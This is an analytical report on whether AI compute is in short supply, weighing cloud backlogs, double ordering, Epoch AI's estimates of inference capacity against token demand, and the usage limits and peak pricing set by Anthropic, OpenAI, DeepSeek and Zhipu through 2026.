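Microsoft's backlog did not grow in the third quarter, even though revenue from Azure, its cloud platform, was 48% higher than a year before. New commercial contracts fell 12% from the same quarter of 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026), a repost of a market commentary. A flat backlog might mean that demand is weakening, that Microsoft is delivering faster, or that it has little capacity left to promise. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, told investors that demand still exceeded supply, according to The Tribune's *Microsoft revenue rises 19% to USD 92.3 billion as cloud growth accelerates* (2026), and some of the capacity Microsoft expected arrived late. Large contracts also come irregularly, so one flat quarter is weak evidence.

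The investment bank Jefferies estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 45–50% of Amazon's backlog in mid-2026, about 40% of Google's and 30–40% of Microsoft's, according to Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?*. Yet they supplied only about 6% of AWS's revenue in the second quarter. Amazon's backlog therefore depended largely on how much the two companies would buy, and be able to pay for, in later years. By September 2026, Microsoft had billed or collected about 10% of its backlog in advance, and Alphabet about 2%.

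These contracts reserve future compute for the developers that signed them, so a cloud company's full order book is a problem mainly for customers who have not signed yet.

### What "sold out" means

Jassy said in October that AWS had sold all its capacity for 2026, most of 2027 and "a good chunk" of 2028. According to The Hans India, he said Amazon always holds some back for on-demand customers but had largely sold "all the big chunks". A start-up can probably still rent a few dozen chips from AWS in 2027, at a high price, but a developer that wants tens of thousands would have trouble getting them.

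A sold-out claim is about how much capacity is reserved, not how much is used. Customers may leave reserved chips idle, as Alibaba's departments did with chips they kept for busy days. They may also sign for capacity before they are ready to use it. Sky News Arabia's *ما مدى واقعية تراكم طلبات بـ1.6 تريليون دولار في مجال الـAI؟*, retelling a Bloomberg report, lists such early signing as one explanation for unfilled cloud contracts, alongside a real lack of capacity.

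How much capacity AWS can sell in 2027 also depends on how much Amazon builds. Amazon plans to double its power capacity between 2025 and the end of 2027, and Jassy has said it may spend more than the planned $220 billion this year. A sold-out company can sell capacity again if a data center opens three months early, but even customers with contracts may have to wait if one opens late.

Early booking was already common before the October statement. In the spring, Amazon reported that customers had reserved nearly all of Trainium3, the latest version of its own AI chip, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Reserving a product before it is widely available shows that large buyers expect a shortage. Even if they are wrong, their reservations can make capacity scarce for everyone else.

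### Double ordering

Buyers who expect to receive only part of what they order have a reason to order more than they need. Suppose ten companies each need 100 servers and the only manufacturer can make 800. If each company orders what it needs, the manufacturer fills 80% of each order. Next time, each company orders 125, hoping to receive 100. Orders now total 1,250, so the manufacturer can fill only 64% of them, and each company still gets 80 servers. If they respond the same way again, each orders 156.

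Real demand is still 1,000 servers and the real shortage is 200, but orders total about 1,560, which makes the shortage look like about 760. If the manufacturer expands to 1,000 servers, every company gets what it needs and cancels its remaining orders. More than a third of the order book disappears, although nobody's needs have changed. If the manufacturer had expanded to 1,500 servers instead, a third of its capacity would be idle.

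A buyer can place the same order with several sellers, take whichever delivery comes first and cancel the others. Each order looks genuine to the seller, and adding up the sellers' backlogs counts the same servers several times.

Cisco, the largest maker of networking equipment, is the best-known example. In the quarter that ended in January 2001 its sales were $6.75 billion, 55% more than a year earlier. In the next quarter they fell 30%, to $4.73 billion, and Cisco took a charge of $2.25 billion for parts and equipment it no longer expected to sell. Paul Kaihla reported in *Business 2.0* in 2002 that customers facing long waits had also ordered similar equipment from Cisco's competitors. The manufacturers who assembled Cisco's products had also competed for the same scarce components, so component makers saw one router order as several.

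Double ordering was only one cause of the collapse. Many of Cisco's customers were internet and telephone companies that ran out of money in the same months, so their orders would have shrunk even without double ordering. The two causes reinforce each other, because customers who lose funding cancel their extra orders first.

The AI market has some protection against this. Dell asks to see the unredacted contract between a specialist cloud company and its end customer, and checks the buyer's finances again before it starts production. These checks should stop a start-up from ordering servers on pure speculation, but they would not necessarily catch a company that used one genuine contract to order the same servers from both Dell and Supermicro. Dell's inventory across all its businesses rose from $10.4 billion in January to $29.4 billion in October. A company with growing sales needs more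 inventory, but it would be expensive to hold if orders vanished.

Cloud customers are less able to place duplicate orders because a non-cancellable contract obliges them to pay whether or not they use the chips. The forecasts behind Nvidia's supply gap carry no such obligation. Customers can still sign for more capacity than they need, in which case the backlog would stay high while reserved chips sat idle or sublets pushed rents down.

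### Incentives and legal limits

Executives have good reasons to stress scarcity. Customers who believe that capacity for 2028 is filling up will sign sooner, for longer and at higher prices. Investors are more willing to accept heavy spending if customers have already reserved the capacity it will produce. Amazon's free cash flow was negative $42.4 billion in the year to September 2026, and on 1 December it priced $13 billion of notes convertible into shares. Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026) pairs Amazon's sold-out claim with Meta's sale of $35 billion of stock, and argues that the hard part is financing the period between signing a contract and delivering the capacity.

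Clarke similarly said on 24 November that server demand was "further ahead of supply" for 2027 than it had been in 2026, according to AskTraders' *Dell Doubles Revenue to $54.94bn on AI Servers and Raises Outlook*. Dell's shares had fallen 11.8% that day before the results came out, and had lost about half their value since mid-September.

Cloud companies also have reasons not to admit a shortage, since doing so sends new customers to rivals and invites questions about why they did not build more. AWS, Microsoft and Google all reported trouble keeping up with demand in October, which makes the claims somewhat more credible, although all three also have an interest in justifying their spending.

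American securities law forbids companies to make materially false or misleading statements to investors, in podcasts as well as official filings, but it restrains some claims more than others. A backlog in a quarterly filing follows accounting rules, and a company that invented contracts would risk prosecution. "Sold out" has no legal definition. The law also protects many forecasts if companies include adequate warnings, so a statement that the shortage will outlast 2027 can be wrong without being unlawful. Dell's $132.3 billion is therefore much stronger evidence than Clarke's view of 2027, even though the orders behind it may later shrink.

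Companies can also follow disclosure rules and still leave out what outsiders most need to know. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Adding It Up* that every numerical threshold for what a company must disclose about a customer or a deal depends on a single year or a single transaction. One such rule requires American companies to disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of a year's revenue. Jefferies estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together provided roughly 1% of Amazon's total sales in the second quarter of 2026 but accounted for nearly half of AWS's backlog.

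## Estimating how much AI use the installed chips could serve

Order books record what customers have agreed to buy, which may be more or less than their users need. Another way to look for a shortage is to compare how much text the world's chips could produce with how much people ask for. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla did this in May 2026 in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* and concluded that demand was probably growing much faster than supply. The article is part of a series that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as informal, opinionated analysis that represents the authors' own views. However, Emberson and Sevilla published every step, so outsiders can check their calculations.

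The estimate assumes that every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025 ran only Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. These are B200 and B300 chips that Nvidia sells in racks of 72. There were about 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, and together they had roughly 40% of the arithmetic capacity of all AI chips. In the basic case, each user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens, gets an answer of 1,000 tokens, and expects at least 35 tokens a second.

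### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The chips process all the tokens of a prompt together and store the results in memory, in the KV cache, so they don't have to reprocess the prompt for every token of the answer. Kimi K2.6 uses about 32 billion of its weights for each token, and each of those weights takes one multiplication and one addition. Processing 8,000 tokens therefore takes 2 × 32 billion × 8,000, or 512 trillion operations. At its peak speed of 720 quadrillion operations a second, a GB200 rack does this in 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the step that compares each token with the ones before it, brings the total to about 1 millisecond per user.

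The rack fetches the weights from memory once for all the users. Moving 500 gigabytes at 576 terabytes a second takes 0.9 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time the arithmetic takes for several hundred users.

Writing an answer requires a new fetch for every token, and a thousand fetches take 868 milliseconds, whether the rack serves one user or five hundred. For every token, the rack must also fetch each user's notes, about 0.28 gigabytes, which adds 0.5 milliseconds per user over the whole answer. The arithmetic takes at most about 0.5 milliseconds per user, so memory limits the speed. Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov describe the same split at Cloudflare, an internet company that hosts Kimi K2.5, in *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*. Cloudflare reads prompts on one set of servers and writes answers on another.

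Emberson and Sevilla instead assume that the rack reads the next users' prompts while it writes, so a round of requests takes as long as the slower of arithmetic and memory traffic. For *B* users at once,

time per round = the larger of 1.5*B* and 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds,

output = 1,000 × *B* ÷ time per round.

| Users at once (*B*) | Arithmetic | Memory | Output of the rack, tokens per second | Speed for each user, tokens per second |
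|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 600 ms | 1,069 ms | 374,000 | 940 |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 1,304 ms | 667,000 | 770 |
| 1,738 | 2,607 ms | 1,738 ms | 667,000 | 380 |

Going from 100 users to 869 raises output sixfold, because each fetch of the weights serves more users. Beyond 869, the arithmetic units are full, so extra users slow everyone down without raising output. A provider that serves few users at once can therefore look busy while producing a small fraction of what its racks could.

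Most large providers probably also use speculative decoding. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, so it needs fewer fetches. This makes text generation about three times as fast when memory is the limit. The ceiling set by arithmetic stays the same, but a rack reaches it with fewer users.

### From one rack to all the Blackwell chips

The article's intermediate figures do not quite agree. The arithmetic time for writing an answer is 0.3 milliseconds per user in one passage and 0.5 in another, which gives a ceiling of 769,000 or 667,000 tokens a second for a GB200 rack. Including details that the short formula omits, Emberson and Sevilla get 610,000 in one place and 640,000 in another. These differences hardly matter, because real machines fall short of the ceiling by much more.

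To find out how far, they compared their predictions with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has nearly the same design. The runs come from InferenceX, a public benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs on many kinds of chips. The theory overestimated output fivefold on average, though by less in the runs with the highest output. They then fitted three corrections: chips reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and each token takes an extra 5 milliseconds. With 8,000-token prompts and enough users, arithmetic is the limit, so the 65% does most of the work:

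610,000 × 0.65 ≈ 400,000 tokens per second per GB200 rack.

A GB300 rack does 1.5 times as much arithmetic, so it should manage about 600,000. There were about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, which gives

27,000 × 400,000 + 21,000 × 600,000 = 23.4 billion tokens per second.

Emberson and Sevilla round this to 20 billion.

The weak point of this estimate is that the largest test runs used much less than a full rack. Nvidia's own benchmark results are some reassurance, at 486,000 tokens a second from one GB200 rack and about 624,000 per rack from 288 GB300s. But Nvidia ran DeepSeek-R1, which is smaller than Kimi K2.6, and sellers tune their machines carefully for such tests, so the close match is partly luck. The GB300 figure was also up to 2.7 times the same type of rack's result six months earlier. Nvidia credits most of that gain to software, so an estimate of what installed chips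 can do goes out of date quickly even if no chips are added.

Longer prompts reduce output. With 25,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, which is typical of a coding agent, the estimate for all the racks is 6 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens in, it is 500 million. A prompt 16 times as long reduces output 40-fold, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation required grows with the square of the length. Each end of the headline range is therefore a best guess for one kind of request, and each has its own uncertainty.

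### How much people use

By May 2026 Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products, counting both prompts and answers. At eight prompt tokens per answer token, that is about 130 million answer tokens a second. Exponential View, a technology newsletter, estimated the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or 5 billion a second.

Emberson and Sevilla concluded that the Blackwell racks could serve all 5 billion with a model like Kimi K2.6 if prompts were short or medium-length. They seem to have compared a total that includes prompts with a capacity figure for answers only. The table converts the 5 billion into answer tokens for each kind of request. The last column illustrates the case where only an eighth of the chips are answering requests at any moment.

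| Prompt and answer length | Capacity, answer tokens per second | World use, answer tokens per second | Share of capacity | Share if an eighth of the chips are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 560 million | 3% | 22% |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 190 million | 3% | 26% |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 39 million | 8% | 62% |

Many of the chips do work other than answering requests, so the 3% does not mean that the other 97% were idle. But it does mean that any shortage in May 2026 had to come from how companies divided up the chips, or from the use of much larger models, rather than from too few chips worldwide to serve all requests. The 62% in the last column is about as high as a service with strong daily peaks can safely average, so even by this rough guess, people who run agents on very long prompts could have faced a real shortage.

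Software engineers are the heaviest users, so Emberson and Sevilla also estimated how many tokens would be needed if others used AI as much as the most enthusiastic companies do. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which works out to about a million answer tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed to spend up to $300 a day, which buys about 25 million answer tokens from Kimi K2.6. There are perhaps 30 million software engineers in the world, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily, which suggests about 14 million daily users. *AI Budget Increases, Fable’s Potential, AI’s Cyber Frontier* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports a similar figure from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who mentioned 10 to 20 million users of agents at a conference in June. Those 14 million engineers would need about 160 million answer tokens a second at Meta's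 rate, or about 4 billion at Apple's limit.

The upper figure is implausible as an estimate of demand at current prices. Fourteen million people spending $300 a day would pay $1.5 trillion a year, while Anthropic expects to reach $100 billion in annualised revenue in 2026, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026). The $300 is also a spending limit for engineers, and few people use their full allowance every day.

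The lower figure is more believable, but it does not show a shortage. Emberson and Sevilla warn that it would be hard to serve these engineers with the chips if every prompt were 128,000 tokens long, but they calculated demand from prompts of 25,000 tokens. If Meta's monthly total consisted of the longer prompts, it would contain far fewer answers, and 14 million people at that rate would need about 30 million answer tokens a second, or 6% of capacity. Any argument for a shortage therefore has to rely on growth in demand.

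### Is demand really growing tenfold?

Emberson and Sevilla's figure of 3.4-fold yearly growth in supply refers to the world's arithmetic capacity. Memory speed is growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year, so arithmetic capacity should limit supply in the long run. Their model gave about the same result for short and long prompts. The tenfold yearly growth in demand comes from Google's token counts and Exponential View's total. If supply and demand kept growing at these rates, use as a share of capacity would nearly triple every year (10 ÷ 3.4 = 2.9).

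Google's figures suggest that tenfold is now too high an estimate of its annual token growth. Google (2025) reported 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month in October 2025, more than 20 times the figure a year earlier. By May 2026 it was reporting 1.2 billion tokens a second, or about 3.2 quadrillion a month. Tunguz gives 480 trillion for May 2025, so usage grew between six- and sevenfold over roughly a year. Since October 2025 growth has been slower, at about 4.6 times a year.

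Growth in Google's direct sales to developers has slowed to a similar rate. Customers used 7 billion tokens a minute through its programming interface in the third quarter of 2025, according to Tunguz, and 32 billion a minute a year later, according to the Indian news site ETV Bharat (2026). That is also a 4.6-fold increase. Other providers may be growing faster, especially those whose coding agents became popular in 2026. Inside OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents has been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That rate will not last a year, because twelve doublings would multiply their use by 4,096.

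Token counts are a flawed measure of demand because they record what providers served, and no provider can serve more than its chips allow. Tunguz suggested in 2025 that a slowdown at Google might come from limits on free users or from a lack of data centres, in which case the count would understate demand. The same limit also weakens the argument that compute is running short. If the tokens served worldwide really grew tenfold while capacity grew 3.4-fold, providers must have made up the difference by using idle chips, taking chips from research, or answering each request with less compute. The tenfold growth is therefore partly evidence of how much room providers had to serve more tokens, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it is left.

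Token counts can also rise without more useful work being done. The Decoder argued that Google's token total mostly reflects computing effort. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Kantrowitz's conference that a typical task in Box's first AI product took 5,000 to 20,000 tokens, while its latest agents may use 1 to 5 million. The increase reflects real demand if the new agents do a harder job, but some of the extra tokens come from passing the same conversation through the model repeatedly.

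### Model size, reuse and price

Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind the token counts are. Emberson and Sevilla guess from prices that Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and larger than GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5 is priced at 7.5 times as much per answer token as Kimi K2.6. If half of that price is profit and Kimi's developer sells at cost, as they suppose, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run. The estimate of 20 billion tokens a second would then fall to about 5 billion if everyone used a model like GPT-5.5. Open models are growing too, and Kimi's next model, K3, has 2.8 trillion weights. At the other extreme, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an Epoch AI estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, which is an upper bound for agents that run on cheap models.

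Prompts have become longer, as Emberson and Sevilla feared. Quilici, Shan, Ibarra and colleagues (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis in August, found that long agent sessions had come to dominate the requests providers handle. They also found that the chips had already processed more than 95% of each prompt at an earlier step and could reuse the stored results. The May calculation treats every prompt as new. If a rack reused stored results for 95% of an 8,000-token prompt, its arithmetic time would fall from 1.5 to about 0.55 milliseconds per user, and the theoretical ceiling would rise from 667,000 to 1.8 million tokens a second. Real racks would gain less, because at 30% of the rated memory speed they would hit the memory limit first. Even so, the estimate of 500 million tokens a second is probably much too low for agents that keep returning to the same long conversation.

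Demand also depends on price, and Emberson and Sevilla estimate demand at current prices. If demand outgrew supply by a factor of 2.9 in a year, the price would have to rise until users cut back enough for supply to meet demand. By the formula used earlier for chip rents, the price of tokens would rise by 71% if the elasticity of demand is 2, and nearly triple if it is 1. Big Technology reported in October that some businesses were already cutting their AI costs by sending work to cheaper models, and quoted the chief executive of SAP, a German software company, as saying that the best model is not always necessary.

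Efficiency gains are the most serious objection to this comparison. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If use at a given level grew tenfold and the compute it needed fell ninefold, the compute needed would rise by only 11% a year while supply more than tripled, so there would be no crunch. But users don't stay at a given level. In reply to people who expect AI to get cheaper, Levie said that "we're outrunning the efficiency improvements". Emberson and Sevilla themselves accept much of the efficiency objection, and expect everyday users to move to small, efficient models while the largest ones become expensive. The evidence for a crunch is therefore fairly good for the newest and largest models and poor for AI use in general.

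### The November index

In November 2026, Epoch AI published *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), which introduces a different measure of supply. Its Inference Performance Index estimates how many agents' requests a chip can handle at once. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an account on the Russian technology site iXBT, each request in the test has 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process. Memory matters far more here than in the 8,000-token case because the chip has to store and fetch a lot of data but process little new text.

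*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Epoch AI's Jason Li, uses the index to estimate growth in the capacity of all the chips sold to date. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, their capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), while their peak arithmetic in 8-bit numbers grew 2.6-fold. Most of the difference comes from the Blackwell chips, which had half of the world's peak arithmetic by mid-2026 but 73% of its capacity for agents. On the index, one GB300 is worth eight H200s. Nvidia advertises a larger gain, up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt, from a test of its own machines with one model at one required speed. A GB300 uses more power than an H200, so Epoch AI's ratio would be less than eight per megawatt, and Nvidia's figure is best read as the top of the range.

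The finding narrows the gap for long sessions with agents, where Emberson and Sevilla thought a crunch was most likely. It widens the gap for requests limited by arithmetic, since 2.6 is below the 3.4 they assumed. That comparison slightly understates what the newer chips can do, because they can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, as the May calculation assumes. The table shows how long demand would take to fill the available capacity if it started at a quarter of that capacity, which is close to the illustration above for 25,000-token prompts.

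| Demand growth per year | Supply growth per year | Yearly growth in the share of capacity in use | Time until demand fills it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.6-fold (8-bit arithmetic, 2025–26) | 3.8-fold | 12 months |
| 10-fold | 3.4-fold (May estimate) | 2.9-fold | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 4.6-fold (November index) | 2.2-fold | 21 months |
| 4.6-fold (Google's sales to developers) | 4.6-fold (November index) | None | Never |

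The choice of supply measure changes the date by at most nine months. Whether there is a date at all depends on whether demand is growing tenfold or at the rate of Google's sales to developers, and the public evidence on demand is much worse than the evidence on chips.

The 4.6-fold growth is also a calculated potential. When Epoch AI checked the calculation with Kimi K3, GB300s delivered about half of the predicted output. The growth estimate would still hold if older chips fell short by the same proportion. If software for the newer chips is less mature, as it often is, actual capacity grew by less than 4.6-fold, and some of the remaining growth may come later as engineers improve the software.

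Epoch AI expects the index to grow more slowly from here. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier. Growth of the whole stock should drift towards that rate, which is almost exactly the one Emberson and Sevilla used in May. The gain from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large. On the index, Nvidia's next chip, the Rubin, counts as only about 2.2 GB300s.

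## Usage limits, peak-hour rules and withheld products

Epoch AI estimated that the world's chips could generate far more text than people ask for, but a single company can still run short of compute at peak hours, such as weekday mornings. Its customers then see lower quotas, slower responses or the withdrawal of a product. These changes can be dated, and the company often gives an official explanation. Companies also limit use to protect profits, stop abuse or keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them, so a limit alone is weak evidence of a shortage.

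### Why a company may ration instead of charging more

Individuals who subscribe to an AI service usually pay a flat monthly fee. An extra request costs them nothing, so the fee does not discourage use at busy hours. Raising it mostly drives away light users. Suppose 95 subscribers each use one unit of compute a day and five others each use 21, for a total of 200, but the company can supply only 160. A daily quota of 13 units per person would cut use to 160 and affect only the five heavy users. Raising the fee until a fifth of each group left would save the same amount of compute, but the company would lose 19 light users and one heavy user.

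A provider can also cut a quota overnight and restore it when new chips arrive, while customers who leave over a price rise may not return. Alderson, a blogger who follows the supply of compute, thinks switching between the leading models is easy. But a smaller quota is effectively a price rise for subscribers who reach the limit. If the quota falls by a sixth and the fee stays the same, each unit costs them 20% more.

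Businesses usually access models through an API, which lets other software connect to them, and pay per token. An AI company can raise these prices directly, but it may also limit use. The table lists the common forms of rationing, with an alternative explanation for each and an observation that would point to a shortage instead.

| Form | Rival explanation | What would favour a shortage |
|---|---|---|
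| Weekly or hourly quotas | Heavy subscribers cost more than they pay | The company also limits customers who pay per token, and loosens both limits when chips arrive |
| Tighter quotas at peak hours | A push to sell more expensive plans | Weekly quotas stay the same, so users can do the same work later |
| Discounts for quiet hours or delayed work | Marketing | The discount covers only quiet hours and lasts for months |
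| Slower answers | Software faults, or cost-cutting | Speed recovers every night |
| Sales caps, waiting lists and invitation-only access | Abuse by resellers, or safety restrictions | Access widens when chips arrive, without new safeguards |
| Outages | Faulty updates or cyberattacks | Failures cluster at weekday peaks |
| Cancelled products | Few users, or legal trouble | The company turns away paying customers and gives the chips to another product |

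### The record since early 2025

The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) have changed their terms as often as the American companies. DeepSeek's entries below come from The News International's *Chinese AI DeepSeek cuts off-peak pricing for developers by up to 75%* and TechNode. Zhipu's come from Bloomberg's *China AI firm Zhipu limits coding agent access as demand soars* (2026), Li and Cash's *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* (2026), and Zhipu's half-year results. The American companies' entries come from Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026), TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026), Anthropic's May announcement, its August notice as reproduced by Reece (2026), Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and Codex Resets' *Usage Limit Reset Tracker*, a log of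 OpenAI's announcements.

| Date | Company | Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | DeepSeek | API prices 50–75% lower from 00:30 to 08:30 Beijing time | Not reported |
| 23 January 2026 | Zhipu | New coding subscriptions limited to 20% of the usual daily number | Surge of users after a new model |
| 12 February | Zhipu | Subscriptions at least 30% dearer for new customers | Rapid growth in users |
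| 13–28 March | Anthropic | Five-hour quotas doubled outside weekday peaks | A "small thank you" |
| 24 March | OpenAI | Closure of Sora, its video app | Narrower focus, growing demand for compute |
| 26 March | Anthropic | Five-hour quotas run out faster at weekday peaks | Growing demand |
| 6 May | Anthropic | Five-hour quotas doubled, peak rule dropped | New capacity |
| July | OpenAI | No five-hour limit in Codex, its coding agent | Freedom to explore a new model |
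| August | Zhipu | Coding subscriptions available to all users | Not stated |
| 17 August | DeepSeek | API prices 4.5 times as high at peak, 2.25 times at other hours | "To allocate resources more reasonably" |
| 14 September | Anthropic | Weekly quotas 25% above the old standard, 17% below the summer's | None |

### Quotas at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's changes in the spring of 2026 are the clearest case of a shortage. The March rule applied from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, when Americans are starting work and Europeans are still working. About 7% of users would reach limits they had not reached before, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Subscribers on the cheap Pro plan were the most affected, while only about 2% of those on the largest plan noticed a difference. Weekly quotas did not change. Anthropic would have had little reason to tie the limits to the time of day if it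 had cared only about the cost of heavy users.

In May Anthropic rented SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and loosened its limits the same day. It also raised API limits "considerably" for its Opus models. API limits are better evidence of a shortage than subscribers' quotas, because API customers pay for every token and a company with enough chips loses money by turning their requests away. Anthropic attributed the looser limits to the new capacity, but SpaceX was to supply it "within the month". Probably either some chips had already arrived or Anthropic was willing to run with less in reserve. That week its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told developers that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen closer to 80-fold, according to Gergely's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?*

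Gergely also wondered whether a lack of compute explained account bans and the removal of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from some $20 subscriptions. That is much less certain, because companies ban accounts to stop abuse, and the removals looked like a test of how to sell the product.

The September change is harder to interpret. Indexed to 100 before 13 May, the standard weekly quota was 150 over the summer and 125 from 14 September, so subscribers got 25% more than in early May but 17% less than in August. The blog post *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026) argues that after four months and four end dates the temporary quota had become the real product. Eight days later Anthropic raised its five-hour quotas again. Looser five-hour quotas and a tighter weekly one suggest that Anthropic worried less about the morning rush than about subscribers' total use. The reason could be a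 shortage lasting all week, or a wish for better margins before the company went public.

OpenAI was more generous that summer, resetting everyone's Codex quotas when the number of users reached eight million and again at nine million. The tracker listed 35 resets by July. OpenAI must have had chips to serve the extra use, though it may have taken them from research to win customers.

Quotas can also shrink by accident. In November OpenAI admitted that it had been undercounting use of its GPT-6.2 models, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*. After the correction, users reached their limits 40% faster on the larger model and 25% faster on the smaller one, so they could do 29% and 20% less work. Some users suspected a shortage. In the same month Anthropic offered paying subscribers a free reset because bugs had used up their quotas too quickly, as Kiến Thức's *Anthropic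 tặng lượt reset hạn mức Claude cho thuê bao trả phí* reported. OpenAI also gave one. A company with no spare chips would struggle to provide free resets, but Anthropic let people use theirs at any time in the following month, which would have spread the load.

### What peak and off-peak terms show about the night

DeepSeek has published the best figures on how demand varies over a day, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reprints. Over 24 hours in late February 2025, DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 eight-chip servers to answer requests, with a peak of 278. This left (278 − 226.75) × 24 × 8 = 9,840 chip-hours a day, or 18% of what the 278 servers could supply, for other work. DeepSeek moved servers to research and training at night. Its night discount had already started, so demand may have varied more before the discount.

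A hypothetical company with a similar usage pattern can illustrate when moving users to quiet hours is enough. It has 1,000 chips, excluding the spare capacity that any service needs. Its peak is the seven hours in which DeepSeek now charges more (9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m.), and its night is the eight hours of DeepSeek's 2025 discount. At the start, an average of 82% of its chips are in use, as DeepSeek's were.

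| | At first | Demand up 20% | Demand up 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed at peak (7 hours) | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,300 |
| Chips needed between peak and night (9 hours) | 850 | 1,020 | 1,105 |
| Chips needed at night (8 hours) | 620 | 744 | 806 |
| Chip-hours short per day | 0 | 1,580 | 3,045 |
| Chip-hours free per day | 4,390 | 2,048 | 1,552 |

When demand rises by 20%, the company turns work away for 16 hours a day, although it could serve everyone if enough users moved to the night. A peak-hour rule like Anthropic's in March suits this situation. When demand rises by 30%, the company is 1,493 chip-hours short even if every chip is busy all night, so it has to cut weekly quotas, raise prices at all hours or get more chips. Demand exceeds total capacity once it has grown by about 22%, because the company at first uses 19,610 of its 24,000 chip-hours.

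DeepSeek may have passed a similar point in the summer of 2026. The Next Web's *DeepSeek breaks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surge pricing* (2026) reported on 1 July that the company planned to double prices at peak hours and leave them unchanged at other times. But in August, the price of a million output tokens from its larger model, V4-Pro, rose from 6 yuan to 27 at peak and 13.5 off-peak. Peak-hour congestion cannot explain why the off-peak price more than doubled. DeepSeek may have been short of chips around the clock, but it was also raising a lot of money and preparing to sell shares, according to Rai's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026). If it gets many more chips and keeps the higher off-peak price, a financial motive will seem more likely.

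The gap between peak and off-peak prices does not measure how many chips are free, because it also depends on how willing users are to shift their work to other hours. A programmer who needs an answer now can't easily wait until midnight. In early 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model cost four times as much at peak hours as off-peak, and its 2026 models cost twice as much. DeepSeek's discount hours were daytime in Europe and America. A company with customers spread around the world would have steadier demand and less free capacity off-peak. Many companies also sell cheaper batch processing, in which requests wait until chips are free, but Alderson considers it a poor fit for agents, which have to finish one step before they can start the next.

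Anthropic's March promotion doubled quotas for all but 30 of the week's 168 hours, and the extra use did not count towards weekly quotas. Goodwill alone would not explain why the promotion left out the busiest hours, though it may well have been a thank-you, as the company said. Alderson suspects that developers already use their quiet-hour capacity for training but would rather sell it to customers.

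### Outages, sales caps and cancelled products

Anthropic's website had 98.92% uptime over 30 days in early 2026, according to Alderson, or nearly eight hours of disruption. Some of its staff blamed growth that was hard to forecast. Anthropic also temporarily removed older models from Claude Code and lowered the default effort setting on Opus 4.6, which controls how much work the model does before it answers. Removing a model saves compute even if few people use it, because its weights take up memory on chips that could serve other models. Alderson reports that Anthropic admitted making these changes to free up compute. This is stronger evidence of a compute shortage than the outages, since fast growth can also cause outages by breaking software.

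Alibaba's cloud service was also struggling at the time. Its large Qwen3.5 model typically generated six tokens a second on OpenRouter, a site that passes requests to many providers. Epoch AI assumed that users expect at least 35. But Alibaba may give requests from resellers low priority, and a single reading cannot show whether the speed recovered at night.

Zhipu capped subscription sales at 20% of their normal level and raised prices three weeks later, exempting existing subscribers from both changes. The cap came with a crackdown on "malicious" use, according to *Computing constraints force China’s Zhipu to restrict sign-ups for AI coding service*, a report of the company's notice. Abuse could not have been the main reason, because the cap also shut out honest buyers and existing users were complaining about performance. By August, Zhipu was running its models on more than 100,000 Chinese-made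 chips, had cut its cost per token by 80% since the start of the year and was selling subscriptions to everyone. It still described the world's supply of compute as constrained.

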